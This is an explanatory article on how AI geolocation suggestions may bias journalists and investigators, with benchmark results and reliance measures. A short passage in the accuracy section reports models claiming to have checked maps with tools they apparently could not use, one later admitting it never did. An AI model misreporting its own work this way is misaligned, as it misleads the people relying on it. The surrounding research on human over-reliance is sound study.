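# Automation bias among journalists and investigators who use AI geolocation suggestions

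## AI-suggested locations and the biases they may cause

Geolocation means working out where a photo or video was taken by comparing what is visible in it with maps, satellite images and street-level images. Journalists and fact-checkers use it to test captions, because a clip of an air strike or a protest proves little until someone establishes which street it shows. Human rights researchers, police officers and military analysts also use geolocation. When the material is publicly available, this work is part of what practitioners call open-source investigation, or OSINT.

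In the last few years, these investigators have begun to get leads from vision-language models, AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text. When asked, these models will suggest where a photo was taken. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, tested recent models for the investigative group Bellingcat and reported big improvements, but concluded that humans remain key. Much of the human's remaining work is checking the model's suggestion. Research on pilots and cockpit automation gives some reason to worry about this step, because people who are given an automated answer sometimes stop looking for themselves. It is much less clear whether this happens to people who geolocate images for a living, since few experiments have tested them directly and most of the evidence comes from other fields, often from students.

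### Geolocation by hand

In *GroundTruth*, Venkatagiri, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues (2019) pieced together the usual geolocation procedure from practitioners' accounts. Investigators first check who posted the image, what the poster claims about it, and whether it has appeared before. A reverse image search, which finds pages with the same or similar images, can settle the last point. Location data embedded in the file seldom help because most social media platforms remove them, and anyone can manipulate what remains, according to Exposing the Invisible, a training resource for investigators.

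Investigators then look for clues inside the frame, such as road signs, business names, phone numbers or an unusual roofline. *Investigative geolocation*, a tutorial from the European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight, sorts these clues by size. Bridges, mountains and large public buildings narrow the search to a city or region, while a streetlamp or a painted kerb can identify the intersection. The reigning world champion of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of random Street View images, told Georgia Tech (2026) that he works in a similar order. He starts with roads and electricity poles, which are often the same throughout a country, and looks at vegetation and architecture once he has identified the country.

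The clues usually yield more than one candidate place. Venkatagiri and colleagues give the example of a photo captioned as a protest in a German city, though the signs and buildings look Austrian. A logo on one building leads to a business with offices in three Austrian cities, so the investigator sketches the scene as it would look from above and compares the sketch with satellite images of each city. After four hours, the investigator finds a match in one of them, which shows that the caption is wrong.

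Matching an image to a location depends on comparing the arrangement of fixed objects. Bellingcat (2023) demonstrated a tool that searches OpenStreetMap, a public map database, for places where the listed features occur together. In the example, the result led to a Street View image of what was plainly the same intersection, although the fountain was dry and the corner shop had a different name. *Building expertise through UGC verification* describes a Libyan case in which the verifier compared the positions of a minaret, a dome and a nearby wall with the satellite image, then checked the rest of the video for more details to compare.

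The last step is to keep a record. EBU Spotlight's tutorial recommends a log with the original web address, the tools, the coordinates and a short note of the main visual cues that confirmed the place. It also recommends checking the coordinates against two separate mapping sources. The whole procedure can take hours or days, and sometimes far longer. Bellingcat needed 19 months to locate one video of a Buk missile launcher in Ukraine. First Draft's *Ukraine and MH17* uses that case to advise against tunnel vision, meaning staring only at the details in the picture.

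### Where the suggestion enters

An AI system can help at several points, for instance by transcribing a sign, but a suggested location comes at the stage when the investigator would otherwise be coming up with candidate locations. These suggestions take various forms. In an early test of the chatbots Bing and Bard, carried by GIJN (the Global Investigative Journalism Network), the testers asked for precise coordinates. They supplied the photo, the date and the city, since investigators often know the general area before they start. GeoSpy, a specialised system, returned about ten ranked candidates with coordinates for each photo, according to Clubic's *90% du temps, une photo de vacances suffit à trahir votre position*. Its maker has since restricted access to law enforcement and government agencies.

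Chatbots can also give reasons for the locations they suggest. EBU Spotlight's *The OSINT prompt for AI-powered image geolocation* has journalists ask for a list of visual cues, the reasoning that links them to a place, a best estimate with coordinates if confidence is high, and a confidence label of high, medium or low. In its worked example, a video of a demonstration in Israel, the journalist read the words "Tel Aviv Museum of" on a building and typed them into the prompt. Google's Gemini returned the boulevard, the square, four cues, the label "High" and coordinates for what it called the approximate centre of the square. The coordinates were given to a tenth of a second of arc, which is about three metres on the ground. Google Maps confirmed the place.

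The answer was right, but a reader who counts the reasons given will overestimate how much the image supported it. One of the two grounds for high confidence was "the definitive identification of the location", which uses the conclusion as evidence for itself. And the most telling clue had come from the journalist.

Reasons of this kind have a related weakness. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* found that the models it tested, with GPT-5 an occasional exception, seemed to turn the photo into a verbal description and search on that. Newer models may work differently, but a verbal list of cues still tends to name types of object that many towns have, such as palms, arches or a balustrade. The investigator's own match depends on how those objects are arranged.

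Suggestions also change how investigators work. Venkatagiri and colleagues watched 11 professionals, including journalists, a police investigator and a military analyst, search satellite images while paid online workers marked the grid cells that might match. The suggestions came from people, so the findings apply to AI only by analogy. The military analyst said he had been "waiting for the inputs to come from others" and then verifying them, which was not how he normally worked. A few of the professionals temporarily hid the marks to avoid being "biased" by them.

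### Three biases on one photograph

Take an invented case. A photo posted after a riot shows a seaside promenade with a white balustrade, a row of palms, a long hotel with arches at street level, a bandstand, and a headland to the left. A model answers that this is the town of Marenza. It gives coordinates, high confidence and four reasons: the palms, the balustrade, the style of the hotel and the curve of the bay. In fact the photo comes from Castelvo, sixty kilometres up the coast. (Neither town exists.)

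Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to stay close to the first value or answer a person saw. An AI suggestion can anchor an investigator even if she distrusts it. For example, if a model suggests the town of Marenza, she might write in her notes, "Not convinced by Marenza. Trying the next towns along." She then searches outwards from Marenza and settles on a place twenty kilometres away, though without the suggestion, the same clues would have led her to a different stretch of coast. A caption or a colleague's passing remark can anchor an estimate just as well.

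Automation bias means giving a suggestion more weight than its reliability warrants because it comes from an automated system, in place of searching for evidence oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it more loosely as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. In this example, an investigator with this bias would write: "Marenza per model, high confidence. Coordinates fall on a promenade. Done." She has opened a map, but even two mapping sources would have shown only that the coordinates lie on a promenade in Marenza, not that the photo was taken there. Independent checking means testing a location against evidence that did not come from the system that proposed it. To do that, she would have had to look for the bandstand and the headland.

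Confirmation bias, seeking or reading evidence so that it favours what one already believes, could lead an investigator to write long notes such as: "Arches match. Palms match. Balustrade matches. No bandstand on satellite, probably removed since. Headland on the right, photo may be mirrored." She has looked at the contrary evidence and explained each piece away. This is hard to police because good matches also contain discrepancies, like the renamed shop in Bellingcat's example. But shops often change their names, whereas a headland on the wrong side counts against the location unless the photo is mirrored. She could have tested for mirroring by checking whether any lettering in the frame ran backwards, but she did not.

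The three biases can occur together, and much of the observable evidence would fit any of them. The published answer "Marenza" fits all three, but it would also fit an unbiased investigator with poor satellite images. Starting the search in Marenza isn't evidence of bias either, since a sensible person tries the most likely candidate first. A short working time might result from automation bias or from an easy photo. Even a log that lists only matching features is weak evidence of confirmation bias, because the log in EBU Spotlight's tutorial has a line for the cues that confirmed the place but none for the features that didn't fit.

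Telling these biases apart requires comparisons. If a wrong town misleads an investigator just as much when a colleague suggests it as when an AI tool does, anchoring is a better explanation than automation bias. If she makes the error only when she has to find the contrary evidence herself, and corrects it when someone shows her that evidence, the problem is how she searches. If she sees the evidence and still explains it away, the problem is how she interprets it.

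### Commission and omission errors

These biases affect how a person reaches an answer, and aviation researchers distinguish two kinds of error that result. The common terms, commission error and omission error, come from work by Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, defines a commission error as following an automated directive without verifying it against other available information, or despite contrary indications. An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

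Publishing Marenza would be a commission error. An omission error could happen even if the model got the town right. Suppose a poster on the hotel wall advertises a concert from three summers ago, but the model's list of cues leaves it out. The investigator works from the list, never notices the poster, and passes an old photo as new.

Skitka's report shows how common both errors can be, though its participants were 80 undergraduates rather than professionals and their task was very different from geolocation. The students tracked a target on a screen while watching gauges and a map, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave wrong directives on another six. The students with the aid knew that it was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate. On average, they still missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events,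 against 0.18 for students without an aid, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Yet the aid improved the overall score from about 84 correct responses to about 89, so counting only the errors it induced would give the false impression that it was harmful.

Participants may have followed directives that the gauges contradicted because they never looked at the gauges, or because they looked and gave them too little weight. Skitka tested this with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined a cockpit in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other one failing, and they chose which engine to shut down under 18 combinations of stated reliability and risk. With choices for the computer scored +1 and choices for the gauges −1, the mean was 0.01, which shows almost no average preference. Skitka concluded that commission errors arise mainly because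 people fail to check. That seems a fair reading of the average, but individuals leaned in both directions. The students were also given reliability figures, whereas an investigator has no such figure for a matching row of arches.

The geolocation study by Venkatagiri and colleagues contains something close to an omission error, with human workers in place of the machine. The workers wrongly ruled out the correct cell in three of ten sessions, and most of the experts avoided areas that the workers had ruled out. In those three sessions, two experts still found the right place, one of them before the workers had marked that cell, but the third, a newspaper director, did not.

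Researchers disagree over whether omission errors belong under automation bias. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) counts both omission and commission errors as results of the bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, tie the bias to incorrect advice and treat missing advice as a separate problem of complacency. The distinction matters to someone checking a photo, because testing the suggested town more carefully guards against a commission error but will not help them notice the concert poster.

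### Pull, checking and acceptance

Whether AI suggestions mislead investigators is three questions, and each needs its own measurement.

- Does the suggestion pull the estimate? The measure is where people place the pin with the suggestion and where they place it without.
- Does it shorten the checking? Here one would count minutes, street-level images opened, features compared and rival candidates ruled out.
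- Does the investigator accept a wrong place? This calls for the share of wrong suggestions that survive to the final answer, set against the errors that people make unaided.

An AI suggestion can shift an investigator's estimate, reduce her checking or lead her to a false conclusion, and evidence of one effect does not establish the others. The investigator in the promenade example may move her pin towards Marenza, then reject the town when she sees that the headland is on the wrong side. The suggestion has then influenced her estimate without causing an error. If she had already thought of Marenza before consulting the model, her estimate does not change, but the agreement may persuade her to stop checking. She may also skip the checks on a suggestion that happens to be correct. She then publishes nothing false, and the habit goes unnoticed until the model is wrong.

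The newspaper director first disagreed with the workers' rating of one cell, then changed her mind, and ended up about 400 metres from the true location. The rating seems to have pulled her away from her own judgement, but she doesn't seem to have hurried her checking, since she used 25 of her 30 minutes and wanted another hour. Another expert in the study received a search area that did not contain the true location, and after six minutes believed that he had found it. His speed alone doesn't show that he was hasty, because the experts who located their photos correctly took between 2 and 27 minutes. There is no record of how long he would have searched otherwise, so his case is evidence that he accepted a wrong suggestion, but not that it made him check less.

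Speed alone is not a sign of bias. Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat, quoted in Willison (2025), compared AI geolocation to swapping a hand whisk for an electric one: "just the same job done quicker", with the result still to be checked. Appropriate reliance means following correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. An investigator who opens the suggested street, finds the bandstand, the hotel and the headland in the right positions, and stops after four minutes has relied on the suggestion appropriately.

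Two ways of checking a model's suggestions might take the same four minutes but let through very different numbers of errors. As an invented example, suppose a model names the right town for 900 of 1,000 photos. An investigator who accepts every suggestion gets 100 wrong. If she compares the layout of fixed features, and 99% of right towns but only 5% of wrong ones pass, she accepts 891 right towns and 5 wrong ones, so about one in 180 accepted locations is false. If she instead checks for the features the model cited, such as palms and a balustrade, and 60% of the wrong towns also have them, she accepts 60 wrong towns along with the 891 right ones, so about one in 16 is false.

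## How far the suggestions deserve to be trusted

Whether an investigator trusts a model's suggestions too much depends on how accurate those suggestions are, which in turn depends on how precisely the location must be identified. A model may name the right country for nine photos in ten but the right street for only one in five. A journalist who wants to know whether a clip shows Syria or Libya can therefore rely on such a model much more than one who wants to know which hospital the clip shows.

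Several groups measured the accuracy of AI geolocation in 2025 and 2026. They tested models working alone, so their results show how good the suggestions are but not what professional verifiers do with them.

### Accuracy by distance

In Bellingcat's October 2026 test, Postma and Ramalho gave each model 52 photos and asked for one set of coordinates per photo. The photos had never been published online, so they could not have been in any model's training data. Besides the main commercial chatbots, the test included Kimi, a model that anyone can download; GeoSeer, a commercial service; and GeoClip, a geolocation model that does not generate text.

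Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photos within a kilometre of the true location, and the best placed more than half within 25 kilometres. Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon performed best, and under specific conditions they narrowed down a location faster than a human could. That makes them useful for leads. But as many as 25 photos could still have been misplaced by more than 25 kilometres, an error that usually means the wrong town.

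The models also rarely failed to return a location. GeoSeer's fast version rejected four photos as unsuitable, and Mistral's model rejected one for lack of information. Kimi gave no coordinates for one photo, and Gemini 4 Argon timed out on another. An investigator can't count on a model to withhold a location when a photo contains too little information to place it.

Postma and Ramalho ranked the models by two scoring rules because the usual one, the GeoGuessr Score, gives almost the same score to answers 500 metres and 5 kilometres out. It follows the game's own formula, as Stanford University researchers reconstructed it, and does score an answer 200 kilometres out higher than one 2,000 kilometres out. Their Mean Log Score runs from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, so cutting the error from 5 kilometres to 500 metres counts as much as cutting it from 500 kilometres to 50. The GeoGuessr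 Score therefore suits someone who wants a region to search, while the other is better for someone who would otherwise have to search the last few kilometres by hand.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) uses a much larger sample of 6,000 photos from a public Flickr collection. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, removed pictures that nobody could locate, such as close-ups, and sampled the rest by continent. The models had no reverse image search, metadata or other tools. Because the models might have seen the Flickr photos in training, Anthropic repeated the test on newer photos and got a similar distribution of results.

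| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

A model's median error is the distance that half of its answers exceed, and it is a poor guide to how often the model finds the exact spot. Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 have nearly the same median, but Kimi K3 comes within a kilometre far more often. It does so almost as often as Opus 5, whose median is less than half that of Kimi K3. Someone who needs to find a street could therefore pick the wrong model by comparing medians.

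Success rates look much higher at coarser scales. In *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues tested nine models on private photos, mostly from Europe. When simply asked for the location, Gemini 3 Pro named the right country for 93% of the photos, came within 50 kilometres for 78% and got the "exact position" for 66%, though naming the right city counted as exact. The sample may be smaller than the 100 photos they describe, because almost every percentage in their results is a multiple of 1/41, as it would be if they had scored 41 photos.

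### The comparison with human experts

Anthropic concluded that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photos. It had no human results on its own photos, so it used results from a 2024 study of 458 GeoGuessr duels. The median error in that study was 151 kilometres for players in the top division, the best 0.01%, and 1,714 kilometres for players in the Gold Division.

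Those players had a different task. They could turn and move around in Street View scenes, while the models got a single still photo, not necessarily taken from a road. Moving around gives a player more clues, but a Street View scene may show a nondescript stretch of road, while people tend to photograph places worth remembering, so it is hard to say which task was easier.

Even a fair match between a model and a GeoGuessr champion would not show how far an investigator should defer to the model. GeoGuessr players guess quickly, whereas an investigator may spend hours comparing satellite images before reaching an answer. A model could therefore beat every champion and still be wrong far more often than the investigator.

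Developers have also understated what their models can do. When OpenAI released GPT-4 Vision, it said the model could do little more than recognise a city or a famous monument, according to Alan Ritter of Georgia Tech. He and his colleagues found that such models could do more.

*明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), a November test by the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), used the same GeoGuessr baseline and got more favourable results for AI. Its fact-checkers collected ten photos from colleagues' phones, each taken in a different country, removed the location data and gave them to six models and tools. ChatGPT's median error was 0.39 kilometres, compared with 151 kilometres for the GeoGuessr champions.

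The Paper warned that ten photos and a single run can't establish how good a model is. ChatGPT placed six of the ten within a kilometre, but even if the photos were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%. ChatGPT also missed three photos by more than 25 kilometres. It finished behind GeoSeer and the Chinese chatbot Doubao on total points, as they were less precise on most photos but more consistent.

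The game's scoring formula, which the paper uses, also barely distinguishes between answers at close range. On one photo from Spain, all six answers fell within a kilometre of the true location, and together they lost fewer than 3 of 30,000 points. Some of those answers could still have been useless to a verifier who had to identify the building.

### How accuracy varies with the photo and the model version

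How hard a photo looks may be a poor guide to how carefully an investigator needs to check the AI's suggestion. The Paper describes a small test in which professional fact-checkers rated the ten photos for difficulty before the models saw them. They considered a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles the easiest, because the photo showed a bus stop sign and a landmark. It came seventh in the models' combined scores, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. The Spanish photo, which the fact-checkers had rated 5 out of 10 for difficulty, came first.

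The low ranking of the Los Angeles photo rests largely on one wrong answer, which is not enough to conclude that how hard a photo is for people is unrelated to how hard it is for models. That answer does show that a model can fail badly on a photo a professional considers trivial. Such an error is a problem because the professional is unlikely to expect it.

The choice of photos also affects the success rate. Clubic reported a test by the security company McAfee in which two free models named the city and country for 87% and 91% of roughly 21,000 travel photos, nearly all from public image databases. In the benchmark by Di Gisi and colleagues, smaller models from the same two families, Gemma and Qwen, found the exact position for only 22% of photos when simply asked for it. Their smaller size probably explains part of the gap, but Di Gisi and colleagues also chose scenes without famous sights,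 while models may have seen many of McAfee's public photos in training. McAfee also had a reason to prefer an alarming figure, because it sells protection against the scams it was warning about.

The news images that journalists mostly need to locate may be even harder than holiday photos from a colleague's phone, because viral clips often come with false captions, and a chatbot that searches the web may find the same caption repeated many times. In February 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact began asking chatbots about claims it was about to debunk, and it counted 39 major errors in five months. In one case, ChatGPT and Grok both said that a fire near Glasgow Central Station was in Tel Aviv. Many of the other errors did not involve location, and Full Fact did not give the total number of answers, so nobody can calculate an error rate.

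Accuracy figures also go out of date, and newer models are not always better. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, a republished Bellingcat article, describes two rounds of tests that Bellingcat ran in 2025. In June, it ran 500 tests with 25 of its staff's holiday photos, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best. In August, it repeated the exercise without five photos it had since published, scoring answers from 0 to 10 for accuracy and specificity. Google's AI Mode came first, while OpenAI's new GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, even in its "Thinking" and "Pro" versions. For a photo of a street with skyscrapers in the background, o4-mini-high had named the street, but GPT-5 Thinking chose the wrong country.

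OpenAI withdrew o4-mini-high when it released GPT-5. As a result, a journalist who had learned in June how far to trust ChatGPT was using a less accurate model in the same product in August. Bellingcat's 2026 results suggest that models have since improved markedly, but the 0-to-10 scores can't be converted into kilometres, so the three rounds can't be combined into a single trend.

The August round also included a beach photo from Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a hotel and a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most of the older models had identified the country but not the town. Many chose Scheveningen, a Dutch resort that also has a Ferris wheel, though on a pier. GPT-5 Thinking and Pro placed the beach in France, and only AI Mode named Noordwijk.

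Other wrong answers also came from matching one conspicuous feature to a better-known place that shares it. Anthropic's photos included a Cape Town pub called the Stags Head. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both linked it to a more famous pub of that name in New Zealand. Sonnet 5's final answer was Wellington, and Opus 5's was Melbourne, Australia. Di Gisi and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro a harbour in Sicily, and it answered Lebanon under one prompt and Crete under another, citing palm trees and boats both times.

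A model's claim that it has checked a map should carry little weight. In The Paper's test, some models described using map tools they may not have been able to operate. After the test, ChatGPT wrote that it had never actually matched the terrain in Google Earth.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Accuracy shows how much trust the suggestions deserve, but researchers need a separate measure of how well people use them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. How often people agree with a system is not enough alone, because someone who accepts every suggestion from a very accurate model will be right most of the time.

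In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed comparing the answers people give before and after they see the advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their two formulas:

- Relative AI reliance looks at the cases in which the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of those cases in which the final answer is right.
- Relative self-reliance looks at the cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of those cases in which the final answer is still right.

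As an invented example, suppose an investigator names the town in 20 photos, sees a model's suggestion for each one and then answers again.

| First answer | Model's suggestion | Photos | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 8 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 6 out of 8, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 2 out of 4, or 50%. She finishes with 14 right answers, four more than she had alone.

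A colleague who starts with the same first answers and copies every suggestion also finishes with 14, because the model was right 14 times. His relative AI reliance is 100% and his relative self-reliance is zero. Their accuracy is the same, even though she can sometimes tell a wrong suggestion from a right one and he doesn't try to. Someone who always picked the better of the two answers would have finished with 18.

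Both measures are needed because a change that improves one can worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) gives an example from outside geolocation. People who saw explanations containing examples had 0.3% to 32.9% higher relative AI reliance than people whose explanations only listed features. But their relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than that of people who saw no explanation. The ranges are wide, and the comparison groups differ. The most likely explanation is that the examples made people more willing to follow advice whether or not it was right.

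The measures fit geolocation imperfectly. They leave out the two photos that both the investigator and the model got wrong, though a careful investigator might have rejected both towns and found a third. They also depend on how "right" is defined, since an answer three kilometres out may be in the right town but on the wrong street. And they can't be calculated without the investigator's own first answer, which is missing when the investigator opens the chatbot before looking at the photo.

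Sample size is another problem, since relative self-reliance in the invented set is calculated from only four photos. If the model were right 95% of the time, a set of 20 photos would contain about one wrong suggestion, so researchers would need hundreds of photos or a set with deliberately added errors. The existing experiments are also weak evidence about professionals, because 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

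### Errors left after checking

For a newsroom, the practical question is how many wrong locations survive. Let *p* be the share of suggestions that are right, and *q* the share of wrong suggestions that checking catches. Out of *N* suggestions, *N*(1 − *p*) are wrong. Checking catches a share *q* of those and misses the remaining 1 − *q*, so *N*(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) wrong suggestions get through. Dividing by *N* gives the share of errors left:

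(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

This is a share of all suggestions, including those the investigator rejects. The share will be higher among the locations she accepts if she has rejected any.

A more accurate model can leave more errors uncaught if people check it less carefully. Suppose a model is right for 80% of photos and an investigator catches 90% of its errors. She misses errors in 2% of photos (0.2 × 0.1). If she then switches to a model that is right for 90% of photos, but checks less carefully and catches only 70% of its errors, she misses errors in 3% (0.1 × 0.3).

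The new model makes half as many errors, so she would accept the same number of false locations if she missed 20% of the errors instead of 10%. As long as she still catches more than 80%, the switch reduces that number. Whether investigators relax enough to miss 20% is an empirical question.

Values of *q* measured in other fields can be low. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants overrode wrong AI advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. With a model that is right 90% of the time, a *q* of 40% would leave 60 errors per 1,000 photos. Investigators who compare street-level images may do much better, so this figure is only a rough guide.

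How much checking a suggestion needs also depends on how precise the location must be. Suppose a newsroom will tolerate errors in 2% of suggestions after checking. If it needs only the country, and its model gets that right 93% of the time, as Gemini 3 Pro did in Di Gisi and colleagues' tests, it has to catch about 71% of the errors. If it needs the location to within a kilometre, and its model is that close for 23.7% of photos, as Mythos Preview was in Anthropic's tests, it has to catch more than 97%.

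The value of *q* depends on the model's errors as well as the investigator's care. An investigator can easily rule out Japan as the location of a photo of Los Angeles, but Scheveningen is a plausible match for a Dutch beach with a Ferris wheel. If a new model mainly eliminates the obvious errors, the remaining errors will be harder to catch on average. Models do not always improve in this way, and GPT-5 wrongly placed Noordwijk in France, but the effect could be large.

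Suppose an older model gets 200 of 1,000 photos wrong, placing 120 in the wrong country and 80 in a similar town nearby. The investigator catches 99% of the wrong countries and 75% of the similar towns, which leaves about 21 errors. A newer model makes only 100 errors, 20 in the wrong country and the same 80 in similar towns. If she checks just as carefully, about 20 errors remain. The share of errors she catches, *q*, has fallen from 89% to 80%, and halving the model's errors has prevented only one false location in 1,000 photos.

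## Does a suggested place pull the investigator's own estimate towards it?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives people either a correct or an incorrect AI location for a photo and then measures where they place it. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Image Geolocation* (2024) comes close, since its 60 participants dropped pins on a map. But it compared groups using different search tools, so it shows how well each group did, not how far a particular suggestion moved anyone's estimate.

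The remaining evidence is indirect. In one study, lay people decided which of two cities a photo showed. In another, professional geolocators got suggestions from online workers. Other experiments used quite different tasks, such as judging moles.

### Weight of advice on a map

The weight of advice, a common measure in psychology, also compares a person's answers before and after she sees the advice. It is the change in the answer divided by the gap between the first answer and the advice. The result is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely. On a map, distances replace the differences:

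weight of advice = distance from first to final estimate ÷ distance from first estimate to suggestion

Suppose a model suggests a town 400 kilometres from where an investigator has already placed a photo, and she moves her pin 300 kilometres towards it. Her weight of advice is 300/400, or 0.75.

This ratio ignores direction. She might instead move her pin 300 kilometres at right angles to the direction of the suggested town, perhaps because the suggestion prompted her to look at the vegetation again. She would be 500 kilometres from the town, up from 400, but the ratio would still be 0.75. A safer measure is the reduction in her distance from the suggestion divided by the original distance. That gives (400 − 100)/400 = 0.75 for the move towards the town and (400 − 500)/400 = −0.25 for the sideways move.

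The ratio is also unreliable when the first estimate is already close to the suggestion. If an investigator starts 2 kilometres from the suggestion and moves her estimate 10 kilometres, the ratio is 5, although the suggestion may have had nothing to do with the move. Researchers therefore cap the ratio. Most cap it at 1, but Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues capped it at 5 in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), because people can become more confident than the advice suggests.

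An average can also mislead. If ten investigators have a mean weight of 0.5, all ten may have moved halfway to the model's suggestion, or five may have copied it while five ignored it. The second seems more likely in geolocation, because the point halfway between two seaside towns is rarely a sensible answer. A simpler measure may therefore work better for towns and streets. Of the cases in which a person first disagreed with the AI, it counts those in which they ended up agreeing. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) call this the "switch" in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*.

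An investigator can give the model's estimate a high weight without being biased. Suppose she is estimating a region, her errors are independent of the model's, and neither errs consistently in one direction. The most accurate average of the two estimates then gives the model a weight equal to her squared typical error divided by the sum of both squared errors. If she is typically 300 kilometres out and the model 100, that weight is 90,000/100,000, or 0.9, so her 0.75 was too low. If the errors were swapped, the best weight would be 0.1, and 0.75 would be far too high.

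### Choosing between two cities

The closest experiment to geolocation is the city task that Vodrahalli and colleagues gave to 94 American adults, who were not professional verifiers. Each saw 32 photos of San Francisco, Los Angeles, Chicago and New York, without major landmarks. For each photo, they chose between two cities on a slider that ran from "definitely" one to "definitely" the other. They then saw advice and could move the slider.

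Both groups of participants received the same advice, based on the average answers of about 50 earlier participants, but one half believed it came from an AI system and the other half believed it came from a person. The researchers told both groups that it was 80% accurate. They ran the same experiment with paintings, sarcastic comments and census records, and a version in which dermatologists decided whether to biopsy a skin lesion. The table shows how often people moved their answers.

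| Task | Advice labelled human | Advice labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| City in a photo | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Period of a painting | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Income from census data | 41.8% | 47.5% |
| Sarcasm in a comment | 39.8% | 34.0% |
| Skin lesion (dermatologists) | 29.8% | 29.7% |

In the city task, labelling the advice as AI made people move their answers more often, but only by 6.3 percentage points. Nearly half the answers moved even when people thought the advice came from a person. Most of the pull therefore seems to come from getting advice at all, and only a small part from believing a machine produced it. Among people who changed their answer, there was no significant difference in how far the two groups moved.

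The effect of the label also depended on whether participants expected AI or people to do better at the task. They thought an AI system would beat the average person at recognising cities, but they expected people to be better at sarcasm, and the human label shifted more answers on that task. An investigator who has read that AI geolocation is superhuman may therefore follow a suggestion that a more sceptical colleague would ignore.

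People who were sure of their first answer changed it less often, and confident advice shifted people's answers more. If a prompt asks a chatbot to label its own confidence, a "High" label on a wrong town will probably move the investigator's estimate closer to that town.

Advice improved the average score in the city task, by 6.2 points with the AI label and 3.7 with the human one. But the average doesn't show what happened when the advice was wrong. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, looked at this more closely. They used the same city task with 79 people, whose accuracy rose from 70.7% to 77.1% after advice. (Both studies released their data in the same repository, so the samples may overlap.)

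The researchers then trained a small neural network on the answers from all four lay tasks to predict when people would move the slider. It predicted the most movement when the advice was confident and wrong. Most people's first answers were right, so wrong advice usually contradicted them. Confident wrong advice clearly shifted people's responses, though many may have moved the slider only because they had become less sure.

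The study mainly found that people's final answers can improve when the AI seems more confident than its record justifies. The advice was right about four times in five, so moving further towards it helped more often than it hurt. An exaggerated "High" confidence rating could do much more damage from a model that usually gets the street wrong.

The city task leaves out much of what makes geolocation difficult. Participants had only two options, so they could not show anchoring by settling on a third town near the suggested one. They also had no reason to compare streets or satellite images. Someone who can check a suggestion against a map may be harder to mislead, although the suggestion may also determine which part of the map they check.

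### When the AI is wrong

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), an experiment outside geolocation, separates the cases in which the AI was wrong. People working alone were right 61.9% of the time and the AI 60% of the time, but the two agreed in only 62.3% of cases. Each was therefore often right where the other was wrong, and combining their answers well could have been more accurate than relying on either alone.

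Participants who saw the AI's answers agreed with it much more often than those working alone, and when it was wrong they did significantly worse than people without it. The paper attributes this to anchoring. The AI had almost no effect on average scores. Two groups that saw its answers, with decision times that depended on the AI's confidence, scored 61% and 61.9%.

That explanation is plausible, but lower accuracy when the advice was wrong isn't enough to establish it. Anyone who gives some weight to a second opinion will sometimes be misled by it, and giving it weight can still be sensible if the opinion is right more often. The stronger evidence is that the overall score didn't improve even though the AI's answers contained useful information. People seem to have moved towards those answers without being good at telling which ones were worth following.

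### Professional geolocators and a crowd

In Venkatagiri and colleagues' study, professionals geolocated photos with help from a crowd, whose suggestions were much vaguer than a chatbot's. A map divided each search area into 144 to 288 cells. Three crowd workers compared each cell with a sketch that the professional had drawn, and the cell's colour on the map showed how many of them saw a possible match. On average, the workers ruled out 43% of the area.

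Ten professionals had search areas that contained the location. Six picked the correct cell, and the other four finished roughly 100, 200, 400 and 700 metres away. In three of those four cases, crowd workers had marked the correct cell as a possible match. Venkatagiri and colleagues suggest that experts might do better if they paid closer attention to the crowd.

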